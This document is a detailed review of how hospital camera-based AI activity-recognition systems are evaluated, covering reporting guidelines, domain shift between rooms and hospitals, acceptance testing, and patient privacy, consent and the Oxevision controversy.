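| Guideline | Type of study | Items that matter most for hospital video |
|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI (2025) | Accuracy of an AI test against a reference standard | How the researchers selected patients and data; whether they set thresholds in advance; how they chose the sample size; whether events are as frequent as in normal use; a table of right and wrong results; confidence intervals |
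| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Models that estimate a patient's present condition or future risk | How the researchers divided the data; numbers of patients and events in each analysis; origin of the thresholds; results with intervals, including for key groups of patients; differences between hospitals |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | First small-scale use in live care | How staff used the system and whether they agreed with it; errors, their frequency and causes; risks to patients; changes made during the study |

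The STARD-AI guideline fits most activity recognition studies if the activity is treated as the disease. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extended a general checklist from 2015, adding or modifying 18 items after a consensus process with more than 240 participants. One item covers whether the data match the frequency expected in normal use, which matters for rare events. Under this item, researchers who tested only on selected video would have to state that transfers were about 240 times as common in their test as in the ten-a-day example.

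TRIPOD+AI suits a model that uses video to estimate whether a patient has delirium or will develop it. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out 27 main items. Its glossary defines evaluation data as having no participants in common with the training data and as representative of the people the model is intended for. Collins and colleagues write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model" and prefer to speak of evaluating a model, because one that does well in one setting may not do well in others.

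DECIDE-AI applies once staff can see the model's output and act on it. A silent trial, in which the model runs on live data but staff never see the results, still falls under the other two guidelines.

All three are guides to reporting, so a badly designed study can follow them perfectly by describing its flaws. Collins and colleagues state that their checklist is not a tool for judging quality and refer readers to PROBAST to assess the risk of bias. Completed checklists can also have gaps. In one filled-in copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, for a study that used sound recordings, the researchers left blank the rows for the intended sample size and for the analysis of errors and fairness, though the blanks at least show readers what to look into. Neither STARD-AI nor TRIPOD+AI has an item for false detections per bed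 per day, so a hospital has to request that figure itself.

### What recent reviews find missing

The most detailed evidence on reporting concerns video from cameras inside the body during surgery. Carstens, Vasisht and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for surgical scene understanding*, reviewed 188 studies of abdominal operations. Of these, 109 divided the data by patient, 56 divided it by frame, which risks putting frames from the same patient in both the training and test data, and 23 did not make the method clear. The median number of patients was 40, and 16% of the studies did not give a number. Only four studies (2.1%) reported confidence intervals, and 68.6% did not report on the model's errors. In 72.3%, the researchers did not mention whether they had left out any footage, so readers could not tell whether the test included ordinary difficulties such as smoke or blood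 on the lens.

*Surgical computer vision for intraoperative decision-support* (2026) reviewed 113 studies and found similar gaps. Nine studies (8%) referred to a reporting guideline for AI. Only 13 (12%) tested a model on data from elsewhere, close to the 10.1% that Carstens and colleagues found. The studies used 41 different performance measures and seldom reported how rare the events were. Researchers also defined tasks differently, dividing the same gallbladder operation into anywhere from four to 12 phases. A single reviewer screened the titles and abstracts, so the review may have missed some studies, but the agreement between the two reviews makes the overall pattern credible.

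Research on hand hygiene is closer to room monitoring. *Artificial intelligence for monitoring hand hygiene compliance in healthcare settings* (Lin, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies, about half of which used computer vision. It classifies 37 as experimental and only one as a diagnostic accuracy study, the type that STARD-AI covers. Most of the evidence came from small technical tests, and few studies formally analysed fairness. The review did not formally assess the quality of individual studies, so it cannot show how many of the reported accuracies depend on leakage.

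There appears to be no comparable count for cameras in ICUs and trauma rooms. The risk is probably greater there than in surgery, because all the video often comes from a few rooms, and every recording from a room shows the same bed, walls and equipment.

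## Moving to another room, hospital or year

Domain shift is the difference between a model's training data and the conditions where it is used. It can come from differences in rooms, cameras, people or clinical practice, and it can develop within one room when staff rearrange the furniture or a supplier replaces a camera.

### How a new site causes errors

Researchers have rarely measured these effects one at a time, so most of the errors in this table are predictions.

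| What differs | Likely error |
|---|---|
| Camera height and angle | From a steep angle, a patient sitting up looks like one lying down |
| Bed type | The detector misses an unfamiliar bed, or a bed that folds into a chair produces a false "patient in chair" |
| Uniforms and clothing | Nurses in an unfamiliar colour count as visitors, and patients in their own clothes do not count as patients |
| Lighting | The detector misses people at night, so the log shows too much time alone |
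| Staffing | A model trained on transfers with two helpers misses those with one |
| Care routines | A hoist moves the patient in a way that never appeared in the training video |
| Patients' age | Small children are harder to detect, and a frail patient's transfer may outlast the model's time window |
| Skin tone | In dim light, the detector misses hands and faces that contrast less with the background |
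| Label definitions | The model times events by the old rule and scores badly under the new one |

Precision also depends on how often patients get up, so it can fall at a new site even when nothing about the images has changed.

Two studies measured the effect of the camera's position. Gerats, Wolterink and Broeders (2025), in *Automated surgical workflow recognition in privacy-preserving depth videos of the operating room*, recorded 21 keyhole operations at a Dutch hospital with three depth cameras in different corners. With the camera that faced both the operating table and the main door, their model misjudged the length of each phase by 54 seconds on average. With either of the other two, which equipment partly blocked, the error was almost two and a half minutes. The researchers trained the model separately for each camera, so a poor position increased the error even after full local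 training. The model did worse with one pair of cameras than with any single camera.

*Clinical3D-Bench* (2026) tested general vision-language models on spatial questions about hospital rooms, including which side of the patient an object is on. The cameras mostly faced the bed from its foot, so the patient's left was on the right of the picture. Guessing would be right half the time and five physicians scored 94%, but 27 of 32 open models scored below 40%, probably because they answered from the camera's point of view. Such a model would score much higher with the camera at the head of the bed, so a good score in one room may depend on the camera's position.

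### LookDeep's test in 11 hospitals

The LookDeep study covers 11 hospitals in three US states, more than any other study of room monitoring described so far. All 11 belong to the hospital network that uses the system and paid for the research. Gabriel and colleagues, who wrote the study, are current or former employees of LookDeep, which also took part in the analysis and reviewed the manuscript.

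The researchers tested each version of their software on the same 10,000 images, which they kept out of training. The images came from patients monitored in the first week of each month over two years. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Version | Hospital images used for training | People | "Patient alone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard detector | 0 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| 1 (early 2022) | 700 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
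| 2 (spring 2023) | 2,474 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| 3 (summer 2023) | 10,133 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 4 (early 2024) | 28,914 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 5 (spring 2024) | 34,239 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The standard detector was trained on everyday photographs. It almost never mistook an object for a person, with a precision of 0.98. Together with its F1 score of 0.41, this implies that it found about 26% of the people in the rooms, perhaps because bedding covered the rest. Training on the first 700 hospital images raised that share to about 75%, and the next 33,500 raised it to about 87%.

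These scores apply to new patients in the same network. Gabriel and colleagues do not report testing on a hospital left out of training, although they had enough hospitals to do so. They report their patients' age and sex but not the accuracy for each group.

The detector learned from images with blurred faces but processes unblurred ones on the ward. Version 5 did slightly worse on the unblurred images.

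### Why whole days scored lower than single images

To test the software over whole days, reviewers watched 54 patient-days of blurred video of ten patients and logged when each patient was alone, to within a second or two. All ten had fallen in hospital, and they came from three of the 11 hospitals. The software agreed with the logs 82% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. At 82%, it is wrong for about 4.3 hours a day, and on a day one standard deviation below the average it would be wrong for almost eight.

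Several differences between the tests contribute to the gap. The logs date from 2023, when the detector's F1 score for people was 0.85. Agreement was also lower at night (80%) than by day (84%), and the software greatly overestimated how long one patient was alone at night.

The clustering of errors probably matters most. A test on scattered images includes many patients and situations, so a blanket that hides one patient causes errors in only an image or two. In a continuous log, the same blanket can cause errors all night. Clustering has little effect on an average over many images, but it makes results vary widely between patients.

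The 82% may also overstate the software's performance. For each period, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, to predict the logged state from the software's output, and reported how often its predictions were correct. If they fitted and scored the model on the same data, it would be at least as accurate as always choosing the more common state. For a patient who was alone 80% of the time, that means at least 80% accuracy even if the software's output were useless.

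Ward averages are more reliable because errors for different patients partly cancel. Gabriel and colleagues report average errors of one to two minutes per hour for the time patients spent moving while alone or with staff present. However, they compared the software's output with a version of the same output in which only the "alone" periods came from the human logs. Errors in detecting movement or recognising staff would appear in both versions, so the reported averages would not include them.

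### Moving models between operating rooms

The best evidence on how room-camera models perform in a new setting comes from operating rooms. Most of it is from researchers at Intuitive Surgical, which makes the da Vinci surgical robot. They placed depth sensors around robotic operations and trained models to recognise steps such as bringing in the patient and preparing sterile instruments.

Sharghi, Haugerud and colleagues recorded 103 operations in two rooms at one centre (*Automatic Operating Room Surgical Activity Recognition for Robot-Assisted Surgery*, 2020). He, Mottaghi and colleagues extended the collection to about 205 operations and added recordings from a second hospital (*An Empirical Study on Activity Recognition in Long Surgical Videos*, 2022). Mottaghi, Sharghi and colleagues tried to adapt a model to a new room without labelling any video there (*Adaptation of Surgical Activity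 Recognition Models Across Operating Rooms*, 2022). The table gives mean average precision out of 100.

| Move | Study | Before the move | After, unadapted | After, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the other room | Sharghi and colleagues | 88 | 63 | – |
| To the other room | He and colleagues | 95 | 76 | – |
| From room 1 to room 2 | Mottaghi and colleagues | – | 76 | 84, without local labels |
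| From room 2 to room 1 | Mottaghi and colleagues | – | 87 | 90, without local labels |
| To a second hospital | He and colleagues | 95 | 73 | 92, with local labels |
| To the latest fifth of operations | He and colleagues | 95 | 94 | – |

The drop of 25 points in the first study overstates the effect of the room. The model for the new room had fewer training videos, and some types of operation took place only in that room. The starting score of 88 was also too high, because camera views of the same operation could appear in both the training and the test sets. A study by He and colleagues kept such views together, and the score still fell by 19 points. It fell by only about four points for new surgeons, about four for new types of operation, and about one for later operations in the same rooms.

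The unadapted model performed poorly at the second hospital despite its high accuracy. It labelled 96% of the video correctly, but its average precision across activities was 53% and its sensitivity 54%.

### Labelling some local video

The 92 in the table came from continuing to train the model on 56 labelled recordings from the second hospital. Training a new model on those 56 alone gave 83, so the first hospital's data was still useful. Retraining only the part of the model that links clips over time, and leaving the part that interprets short clips unchanged, gave 91. Hospitals with little computing power could therefore do most of the adaptation with little computation, although they would still need the labels.

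The evidence is thin because He and colleagues tested on only ten recordings. They split the second hospital's 66 recordings at random and do not mention keeping views of the same operation together, although they did so for the first hospital. If the second hospital also used four sensors per operation, its recordings came from only about 17 operations, and the scores after adaptation may be too high because views of the same operation could be in both the training and test sets.

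Adapting a model with too few labelled videos can make it worse. *SurgStreamer* (2026) adapted a model to a new collection of gallbladder operations filmed by cameras inside the body. The model's event-level F1 score was 0.235 before adaptation and fell to 0.149 after training on one local video, probably because the model learned the peculiarities of that operation. Three videos brought the score back to about the starting level, and ten raised it to 0.327. Retraining the whole model on all the available local videos raised it to 0.449.

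The first 700 LookDeep images suggest that detecting beds and people takes fewer labels than recognising activities. *Prediction of surgery start for automated anesthesia using draping detection* adapted a bed detector with 350 images from five operating rooms at Kyoto University Hospital. The study excluded operations in which the drapes were transparent or equipment blocked the view of the bed, so hospitals cannot rely on its results in those conditions.

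### Adapting without labels

Mottaghi and colleagues let the model label the new room's video itself:

1. The model trained in the first room classifies short clips from the second.
2. The software rescales the predictions so that the overall mix of activities matches the first room's.
3. It keeps only predictions with a confidence above 0.9 and treats them as labels.
4. It discards many clips of common activities, so that rare ones still influence the training.
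5. The model then trains on altered versions of these clips, some of them speeded up or slowed down.

Adaptation helped only when it included the second and fourth steps. Without them, mean average precision in the new room fell from 76 to 72, because the model trained on its own confident mistakes. With them, it rose from 76 to 84. If a model trained in the new room could reach 95, as He and colleagues' best model did on a random split, adaptation recovered about two-fifths of the precision lost by changing rooms.

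The second step could cause errors in an ICU. If patients in the new unit get up half as often as those in the old one, rescaling will push the model towards reporting too many transfers.

He and colleagues applied the method at their second hospital and reported 89, which they describe as achieved without labels. But according to their appendix, they used labels from the new hospital to retrain the part of the model that links clips over time. Retraining only that part and leaving the clip model unchanged gave 91, so the unlabelled adaptation gave no measurable benefit at this hospital.

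### Training on many hospitals

A model trained on video from varied rooms is less likely to rely on the features of any one room, but it still needs testing at a hospital that supplied no training video. *Evidence-Aligned Benchmarking and Learning for Medical Video Language Models* (2026) reports such a test for surgical video. Although the final model was trained on varied data, its overlap score for locating what a question asked about was 72.5 out of 100 on one outside collection but only 38.9 on another.

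The evidence for room cameras comes mainly from vendors. Apella, which sells operating-room monitoring, reports F1 scores above 0.98 for events such as the patient entering the room, measured on more than 100,000 operations. Its account does not mention testing on hospitals left out of training. *Measuring provider-level differences in perioperative workflow using computer vision-based artificial intelligence* (Loo, Mcglennen and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed study behind the claim, used the system to compare staff across 2,502 knee replacements at one regional health system.

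### Using a general model without training

A general vision-language model isn't trained on one hospital's data, so its performance should drop less in a new setting, though it may start lower. In *Clinical3D-Bench*, the best model without task-specific training scored 53.6 out of 100, at least 20 points below a small model trained on computer-generated hospital rooms. On the two outside collections of surgical video, the strongest commercial model, GPT-6 Luna, scored 37.0 and 36.8, far behind the specially trained model on the first and only two points behind on the second.

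In hospital rooms, the main evidence is the ICU test by Durante and colleagues, in which the best model found 61% of the actions. The model had not been trained on Stanford's video, but the researchers defined the actions with clinicians, and staff at another hospital might describe the same care differently. The researchers have not published results from a second site. For newborn resuscitation, Guerriero and colleagues tried using a second model to turn their small model's free-text descriptions into labels, but training on labelled clips worked much better.

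No published study appears to have tested an activity recognition model for adult ICUs or resuscitation in a hospital outside the model's training data. Yeung and colleagues tested their model in the same seven rooms where its training video was recorded. Neonatal intensive care may be further ahead, since Dadashzadeh and colleagues cite a multi-centre trial of cameras that monitor whether babies are asleep, but that trial concerns the babies' state, not the care staff give.

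A hospital that can label video should probably start with a model from elsewhere and train it further on a few dozen local recordings, because this approach has produced the strongest results. Software may make this easier. *MedAdaptAgent* (2026) describes a program that chooses an adaptation method for medical images and compares the adapted model with the original before release. The comparison is also worth doing by hand, because further training on one local video made a model worse.

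### An acceptance test for a new site

The hospital should first write down its own definition of each event and label a few dozen clips with it. If the supplier's labels differ on those clips, the hospital and supplier need to agree on a definition before anyone measures accuracy. The hospital then sets two limits based on what the ward can tolerate. To use invented figures, the model must find at least 80% of bed exits and make no more than one false detection per bed per day.

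To allow for chance, the hospital compares each limit with the unfavourable end of the score's 95% confidence interval, not with the score itself. With 100 independent bed exits, the lower end of the interval is above 80% if the model finds at least 88. A model that finds 90% of exits in the long run would pass this test about four times in five. If each patient contributes four exits, and results within a patient have the correlation of 0.3 used earlier, the test needs about 190 exits from 48 patients. At the rate nurses flagged transfers at LDS Hospital, a 20-bed unit would take about a week to reach 190 transfers of all kinds, but nearly four weeks to reach 190 bed exits.

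To estimate the false detection rate, a reviewer checks everything the model flagged during 20 full days of recording, each from a different patient. If 11 or fewer of these detections are false, the upper end of the confidence interval for the rate is below one per day.

Apella recommends an F1 score of at least 0.98 for real-time decisions about individual operations and advises against using any system below 0.90. Apella itself reports more than 0.98, so these thresholds favour the company. They are less suitable for bed exits because the F1 score changes with how often patients get up, whereas the two limits above relate directly to missed exits and extra work.

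If the model fails and the hospital adapts it, the retest needs new patients, so the simplest approach is to set some patients aside at the start.

### Checks by patient group

A model can perform well on average and still fail in a small group of patients. If it finds 13 of 15 bed exits by patients with dark skin, the confidence interval runs from 62% to 96%, which is too wide to show whether the model meets the limit. If it finds 45 of 50, the interval runs from 79% to 96%. The hospital therefore has to collect extra events from smaller groups rather than rely on a random sample.

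Results should be checked separately by age and skin tone. Day and night also need separate results because many cameras switch to infrared in the dark. So do patients who use a walking frame or wear their own clothes. Gabriel and colleagues' labellers marked images of patients in street clothes as exceptions, which suggests that even people sometimes had trouble telling who the patient was.

### Repeating the test

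Each software update needs a new test, even when the supplier has added training data. Two of LookDeep's updates lowered the F1 score for "patient alone", from 0.91 to 0.88 and later from 0.94 to 0.92.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New software version | Run the old and new versions on the same stored local test video |
| Camera moved or replaced | Have staff act out 20 bed exits in that room |
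| New beds, furniture or uniforms | Act out 20 exits in a few of the changed rooms |
| New ward or different patients | Full acceptance test |
| No known change | Review 50 detections a month and a few random hours each quarter |

Acting out 20 exits takes less than an hour but reveals only large drops in sensitivity. A model that still finds 90% of exits will miss five or more of the 20 only about 4% of the time, so five misses are a good reason to investigate. If sensitivity has dropped to 60%, the model will miss at least five about 95% of the time, but if it has dropped only to 80%, this will happen about one time in three.

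Between tests, the software can also monitor for gradual changes, such as in the number of detections per bed per day or the share of time in which the detector finds no bed. Gabriel and colleagues suggest an alert when the model's confidence is unexpectedly low for several predictions in a row. None of these signs identifies the cause. Detected bed exits could fall because a camera was knocked out of position or because the patients that week were too ill to get up, and someone has to look at the video to find out which.

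## Patients' privacy and consent

Most of the tests described so far require someone to watch recordings of patients, many of whom are undressed, confused or unconscious. A hospital must therefore decide what authority it has to record them before it can test the model, and that depends first on the purpose of the recording.

### Care, quality improvement or research

The same recording can be used for care, quality improvement and research. A camera that warns nurses about falls is part of care, and trauma video review is quality improvement. Research is meant to produce knowledge for use elsewhere, and it normally needs an ethics board's approval and the participants' consent.

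*The pace of a trauma resuscitation* (van Maarseveen, Ham and colleagues, 2022) compared experienced trauma surgeons with recently qualified ones in Utrecht, using recordings of 32 resuscitations from one week. The ethics board waived its review. The hospital's legal department agreed that neither patients nor staff had to consent, because the hospital already recorded resuscitations for its quality audits. But the researchers published the comparison in a journal, so they used the recordings for research as well as audit.

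The depth-sensor study at LDS Hospital was research from the start. The ethics board waived consent because it judged that the study posed no more than minimal risk. US federal rules also require, among other conditions, that the research be impracticable without a waiver. The study plausibly met that condition, because it recorded seven rooms around the clock and one refusal could have meant switching off a sensor for days. Yeung and colleagues used no clinical data, which limits what a leak could reveal. A follow-up study that linked the video to patients' charts would be harder to justify as minimal risk.

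On a ward in Chuncheon, South Korea, patients sign a consent form for video monitoring when they are admitted. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) later used medical records to compare falls before and after the cameras were installed. The ethics board waived the need for separate consent to that study.

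| Setting | Purpose | Consent | Limits on the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICU, Salt Lake City | Research | Waived | Depth images only, no clinical data |
| Trauma room, Utrecht | Quality audit | None sought | Deletion after 14 days |
| Shared rooms, Chuncheon | Care | Written, at admission | Blurred display, no sound, deletion after one day |
| ICUs, Mayo Clinic | Research | Patient or representative | Touchscreen that stops recording |

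### Consent for a sedated patient

Many ICU patients cannot consent for themselves. In the Mayo Clinic's delirium study, Raghu and colleagues assess each patient before asking for consent. If the patient has delirium or dementia, or is too drowsy or agitated, they ask the patient's legal representative instead, and confirm with the patient once he or she can decide. Participants give separate permissions for showing their video in presentations, using it in later research and sharing it with other institutions, so someone can help the hospital's own researchers without agreeing to appear on a conference slide.

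Asking every patient for consent can limit who ends up in the data. The Mayo team enrolled fewer than a quarter of the patients they approached, and 91% of those enrolled were White. They also excluded patients who needed an interpreter. A model trained on such a group may work less well for other patients, which is the best argument for waiving consent. But some of the patients who weren't enrolled presumably refused, and under a waiver the team would have recorded them anyway. Consent is still workable in an ICU, since Dai and colleagues obtained it to film patients in Taiwan.

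The rules on who may decide for an adult who cannot consent differ between countries. In a Danish study of cameras for restless patients, relatives gave consent for 39 of the 44 participants. For mental health wards, NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* gives this power to someone with a lasting power of attorney or a deputy appointed by a court. If there is no such person, staff consult the family, including a husband or wife, and decide in the patient's best interests. The guidance also requires staff to reassess patients whose condition changes and to seek their consent once they can give it. In an ICU, a natural time to ask would be when an awake patient tests negative for delirium.

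There is no time to ask for consent before recording a resuscitation. A hospital can treat the recording as an audit, as Utrecht does, or record first and delete the video if the patient later refuses. For children, a parent decides, as at one US children's trauma centre.

The way a hospital asks for consent also affects whether patients agree to monitoring. *Attitudes Towards Remote Monitoring for Falls Prevention* (Stephen, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies from hospitals and aged care. One hospital that asked for consent had low consent rates, which its researchers attributed to privacy concerns. Hospitals that monitored patients unless they refused had far fewer refusals. A low refusal rate in an opt-out system is therefore weak evidence that patients agree to monitoring.

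### Other people in the room

In Chuncheon the cameras cover eight rooms with four or five beds each. Each ceiling camera films the whole room, so it would still record a bed even if software hid that bed from the display. A patient who refuses would need another room, which some hospitals may not have. Stephen and colleagues mention the same problem in shared rooms where only one patient needed monitoring.

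Visitors rarely sign a consent form, but a notice at the door can tell them what the camera is for, whether it records sound, how long the hospital keeps the video and whom to ask to turn it off. The notice should also state whether anyone is watching the video. In Australian aged care, families assumed that staff watched the screens continuously. This was not always true, and the assumption may have falsely reassured them about their relatives' safety.

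Microphones like those Gao and colleagues used to recognise trauma procedures would also pick up family conversations, and some US states require everyone in a private conversation to agree to being recorded. The Chuncheon system runs with its audio disabled.

### Who can switch the camera off

At the Mayo Clinic, patients, families and staff can stop and restart the recording on a touchscreen. In many US hospitals, a technician watches the video from another room and turns on a privacy screen when a nurse or patient asks. In Chuncheon, closing the curtains for a procedure blurs the image further but does not stop the camera. A sedated patient cannot use any of these controls and depends on a nurse remembering to use them.

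A patient also has to believe that the camera is off. Stephen and colleagues describe a palliative care patient who asked staff to cover an inactive camera. When hospital policy prohibited this, the patient lost trust in the staff and threatened to leave against medical advice. A cover costs almost nothing and can reassure even a patient who does not trust the software.

Pausing the camera leaves gaps in the data, and staff will pause it most often for washing, toileting and dressing, when patients move a great deal and often need help. The log should mark these periods as unobserved, as it should when a curtain is drawn, or it will underestimate how much patients move. Ending each pause automatically after a set time, with a light to show that recording has resumed, would prevent the camera from staying off all night because someone forgot to turn it back on.

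### What to keep, and for how long

Most of the hospitals in the review by Stephen and colleagues showed live video without recording it, to reduce concerns about privacy and consent. But recording can benefit patients. At a British hospital, staff had to assume that anyone who fell unseen had hit their head, and to check them every 15 minutes. Replaying the fall could show that the patient had not hit their head, so they could sleep.

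A system can also discard images as soon as it has processed them. *Touchless monitoring of neonatal activity* proposes a depth camera that would work like a heart monitor, computing a baby's activity at the bedside without recording the video. This suits a finished product, but a hospital needs recordings to test or improve a model.

Short storage periods make that difficult. At 32 resuscitations a week, the Utrecht server never holds recordings of more than about 64, while Zhang, Marsic and Burd used 183 for their phase model. In Chuncheon, staff would have to label a fall within a day. Collecting enough bed exits for the acceptance test described earlier takes nearly four weeks in a 20-bed unit. A hospital could delete most video within days and keep a small test set for years, with specific consent from the patients in it.

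Keeping video to train a model is also a different purpose from monitoring the patient. Under NHS England's guidance, data collected for a patient's care should serve no other purpose unless the patient consents or another lawful basis exists. A supplier who wants to use ward video to improve its product therefore needs separate consent or another lawful basis. Consent forms should also explain what happens if a patient withdraws. The hospital can delete the recording, but the recording will still influence any model already trained on it unless someone retrains the model without it.

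### Identifying people in depth or blurred video

Yeung and colleagues describe depth sensors as providing visual information while preserving privacy. Depth images hide the face, skin and hair, so a person who glimpses one on a screen is unlikely to recognise the patient. However, in *Recurrent Attention Models for Depth-Based Person Identification* (2016), Haque, Alahi and Fei-Fei trained a network to identify people from depth video alone, using their body shape and movement.

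Walking is especially distinctive. In *GaitSet* (2019), Chao and colleagues identified people from silhouettes, which contain even less detail than depth images. In a standard test with 50 people, the software picked the right person 95% of the time when everyone walked normally and 70% when they wore coats. Most ICU patients walk little or not at all, so the privacy risk is greater for staff and visitors. The software needs an earlier recording of the person for comparison, which an outsider would seldom have.

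Blurring a patient's face leaves their body, clothes, tattoos and surroundings visible. In *Faceless Person Recognition* (2016), Oh and colleagues found that a handful of tagged photographs was enough to threaten people's privacy on social media even when their faces were obscured. McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov showed in *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016) that neural networks could recognise faces even after blurring or pixelation. Covering the face with a solid block removes the facial information, but the rest of the image can still identify the patient.

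Hospital patients are much easier to identify from a recording's label than from its images. Anyone with the admission list can identify the patient in a recording labelled "room 3, 4 March, 14:02", whatever kind of sensor made it, even if only a skeleton video or a plain text log is kept. Removing the room number and shifting all dates by a random interval would protect patients better against this than changing from colour to depth. The Mayo team states that it cannot de-identify its video because its software needs to detect faces. It keeps the video on an encrypted computer that only approved staff can use.

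### What HIPAA and the GDPR require

In the United States, the main law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The European Union has the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the United Kingdom has its own version.

| Question | HIPAA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Must patients consent to video for care or quality improvement? | No | Not if another legal basis applies and the use meets one of the extra conditions for health data |
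| For research? | Written authorisation, or a waiver from a review board | Explicit consent, or a research exemption in law with safeguards |
| When is video anonymous? | After removal of 18 kinds of identifier, or if an expert finds the risk very small | When nobody could identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used |
| Does it protect visitors? | Generally no | Yes |
| How long may the hospital keep video? | No limit | No longer than the purpose requires |
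| Does it protect patients who have died? | For 50 years | No, but countries may add rules |

HIPAA's 18 identifiers include full-face photographs and comparable images, and any date relating to a patient that is more precise than the year, such as the day of admission. A depth recording with its original timestamps therefore remains protected health information even though it shows no face. Under the GDPR, replacing names with codes does not make data anonymous if someone can still match the codes to people. A hospital that keeps both the recording and the admission list will usually have to treat the recording as personal data.

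Both laws require the hospital to have a contract with any supplier that handles its video. The GDPR also requires the hospital to tell people it is recording them, and to assess the risks in advance when it processes health data on a large scale. If the hospital relies on consent, withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The Utrecht arrangement is possible in principle because consent is only one of several legal grounds, and managing health services can be another. The hospital chose the 14 days itself, as neither law sets that period.

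### Harm when nobody can be named

Even if a hospital's recordings were truly anonymous, patients who knew that a camera was pointing at the bed might wait too long to use the commode or refuse a wash. A confused patient might take the camera as proof that someone was spying. A silhouette can also reveal that a person is naked, tied to the bed or being turned by two nurses, which may be humiliating even if no viewer knows who it is. Anonymity also does not stop staff from visiting the bedside less often because they trust the screen, or prevent worse results for patients whom the model detects poorly.

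In *Ethical issues in using ambient intelligence in health-care settings*, Martinez-Martin, Luo and colleagues accept that sensors could improve care, but see ethical problems in privacy, data management, fairness and informed consent. They argue that solving these problems matters for individual projects and for the acceptance of the whole field. Their group includes Haque and Fei-Fei, two of the researchers who showed that depth video can identify people.

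### What patients and families have said

Studies of video monitoring in hospitals have mostly asked staff for their views. Of the 35 studies that Stephen and colleagues reviewed, 86% covered staff attitudes and only one dealt exclusively with patients. That one was a conference abstract in which clinicians interpreted the patients' experience. Most of the systems were ordinary cameras watched by technicians or nurses, and only about a fifth of the studies involved software that raises alerts.

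The most informative survey, from one US study, covered 52 patients and relatives. While 42% said monitoring protected patients' safety very well and only 6% expressed concerns, 33% said nobody had explained the monitoring and 44% said nobody had explained how the hospital protected their privacy. People who do not know whether a camera records or who is watching have little basis for raising concerns, so more than 6% would probably object if they were fully informed.

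In another study, patients and families found a camera less intrusive than a person sitting in the room all day. Some aged-care residents wanted constant monitoring, while others did not want a camera in their room. Nurses in a Dutch study were more likely to regard video observation than a bed alarm as a form of restraint. These differences favour deciding for each patient over setting one rule for a whole ward, although a fixed camera in a shared room makes that difficult.

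### The dispute over Oxevision

There has been heated argument about Oxevision, a camera system that English mental health trusts (the public bodies that run services) have installed in patients' bedrooms. It monitors movement and measures pulse and breathing rate from a distance. According to Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*, half of England's mental health trusts have used it. The Lampard Inquiry, a public inquiry into deaths of patients under mental health services in Essex, has been examining the system.

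Campaigners object to the loss of the only fairly private space on a ward, and to cameras that patients did not agree to. Tammy Smith told the inquiry that monitoring had contributed to the paranoia of her daughter Sophie Alderman, who feared being spied on and killed herself in 2022. Lawyers for bereaved families also argue that staff relied on the system instead of visiting patients. They say staff muted the alerts for Elise Sebastian, who died in 2021 aged 16, and left her alone for nearly 30 minutes. EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension* reports that five patients at the Essex trust died by suicide or unexpectedly over two years while under Oxevision monitoring, but notes that this does not establish that the system caused the deaths.

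Privacy is also part of the case for the system. Staff on these wards check patients through the night, and Oxford Health, one of the trusts, hoped the system would disturb patients' sleep less and give them more privacy. In seclusion rooms, where staff isolate a patient who may harm others, it can measure vital signs without anyone approaching. Laura Cozens of LIO, the company behind Oxevision, said the system had supported staff in 1,774 incidents that could otherwise have caused serious harm. The figure has no comparison group, so it does not show how many patients would have come to harm without the camera. When asked whether filming someone 24 hours a day was a very significant invasion of privacy, Cozens answered "Possibly, yes".

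The trusts' consent rules vary widely, as the Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026) shows. The campaign group Stop Oxevision gives its account of the rules in Essex in *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026).

| Trust | Where it uses Oxevision | Consent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Health | 25 of 26 mental health wards | Off until the patient agrees, but staff may override this for a patient who cannot decide |
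| Essex Partnership | Inpatient wards | Off until the patient agrees, since a 2026 ombudsman's ruling |
| North East London | Seclusion rooms and suites for people detained by police | On by default |
| East London | Seclusion rooms only | No standard process, and opting out needs clinicians' agreement |

The Essex trust changed its rule after the ombudsman ordered it to compensate a patient over its use of the system. However, written rules may not ensure valid consent. North East London had required patients' agreement in bedrooms since 2023, but its own 2025 review found little evidence that consent was informed, voluntary and free from coercion. Partly for this reason, the review recommended removing the system from all bedrooms. Patients whom the hospital can legally detain may worry that refusing will count against them, and a consent form cannot remove that worry.

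NHS England's guidance, published in February 2025, says that staff should always seek consent from patients able to give it and must never apply a technology as a blanket measure across a ward. Each patient's care plan must explain why staff are using the technology and how the patient can withdraw. The guidance also rules out using technology to make up for low staffing. CQC, England's care regulator, likewise expects an individual care plan or risk assessment in its *Brief guide*. NSUN, a network led by people who have used mental health services, called NHS England's guidance vague and weak because it does not oblige trusts to follow it. The charity Rethink Mental Illness took a middle position in a 2025 update to *Our position on Oxevision, the new monitoring system in mental health units* (2023), asking trusts to pause until they could show that they followed the principles in practice.

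Michael (2026) reports in *Residential care services will have to declare where CCTV is being used* that these services in Ireland will have to state where they use cameras and why, and review the technologies they already have.

Some of these objections are weaker in an ICU than in a psychiatric bedroom, because ICU patients usually stay for days, have staff near them most of the time and expect monitoring. The closest parallel is the seclusion room, where East London does not routinely ask for consent because patients are often too unwell to discuss it. The same reasoning would cover most sedated patients, leaving only the hospital's own rules to protect them.

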